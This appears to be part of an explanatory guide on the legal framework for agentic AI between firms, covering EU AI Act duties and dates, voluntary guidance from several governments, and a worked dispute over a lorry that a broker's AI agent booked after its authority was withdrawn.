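- A firm that supplies a tool or component needs a written agreement with the provider about the information and technical access it will give. There is an exemption for most free and open-source tools.
- The deployer has to follow the instructions, assign people to oversee the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months.
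- A deployer that substantially modifies the system, or puts its own name on it, can take on the provider's duties.

Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to give technical information to firms that build on their models. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery.

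### Rules and advice

Governments have also published voluntary guidance. The cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States have issued joint guidance on agentic AI services. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) asks firms to limit an agent's risks in advance and keep people accountable for what it does. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is examining how existing identity and authorisation standards could apply to agents, and in early 2026 it asked for comments on a concept paper.

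| Source | Status | Relevance to the freight booking |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts between the firms | Binding on those who signed | Spending limits, notice periods and caps on liability |
| GDPR | Binding | Names and contact details in the booking and the logs |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Binding since August 2025 | Information from the model developer |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Probably none |
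| Five Eyes guidance | Advice | Security of the agents |
| Singapore's framework | Voluntary | Assigning responsibility inside each firm |
| NIST's work on agent identity | In progress and voluntary | Possible future standards for identifying agents |

Advice can still have legal effects. The manufacturer can write parts of it into its contract with the broker, which makes them binding between the two firms. A court may also consider official guidance when deciding whether a firm took reasonable care.

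### A dispute over one lorry

Suppose the employee cancels the filter order at 14:30, and the manufacturer withdraws the authority it gave the broker's agent. At 14:40 the agent books a lorry. The driver finds nothing to collect, and the carrier charges €280 to the manufacturer's account. The manufacturer objects that it had withdrawn its authority ten minutes before the booking. The broker replies that the token was valid until 15:00, and the carrier wants to be paid for the trip.

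These records would settle most of the dispute:

| Record | Who holds it | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal message with the trace identifier | Manufacturer | Whether and when the manufacturer sent it |
| Signed receipt for that message | Manufacturer, from the broker | Whether it arrived before the booking |
| Token and booking request | Carrier | Whether the booking was within the limits |
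| Result of the token check | Carrier | Whether the carrier relied on the expiry time alone |
| Contract terms | All three firms | Whether the carrier may rely on an unexpired token |

If the broker signed a receipt at 14:31, it should bear the €280, because its agent made the booking nine minutes after the broker learned of the withdrawal. If the manufacturer never sent the withdrawal message, it should pay. In either case the carrier should get its money, provided the booking was within the token's limits and the contract allowed the carrier to rely on the expiry time.

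Responsibility is hardest to assign when a withdrawal message leaves the manufacturer but never reaches the broker. Both logs would be accurate, and neither would show who should pay. The contract could provide that a withdrawal takes effect only when the broker confirms it, so the manufacturer would have to resend the message or phone. The firms should agree on that rule before the first booking, because a lawyer could easily charge more than €280 to argue the point afterwards.
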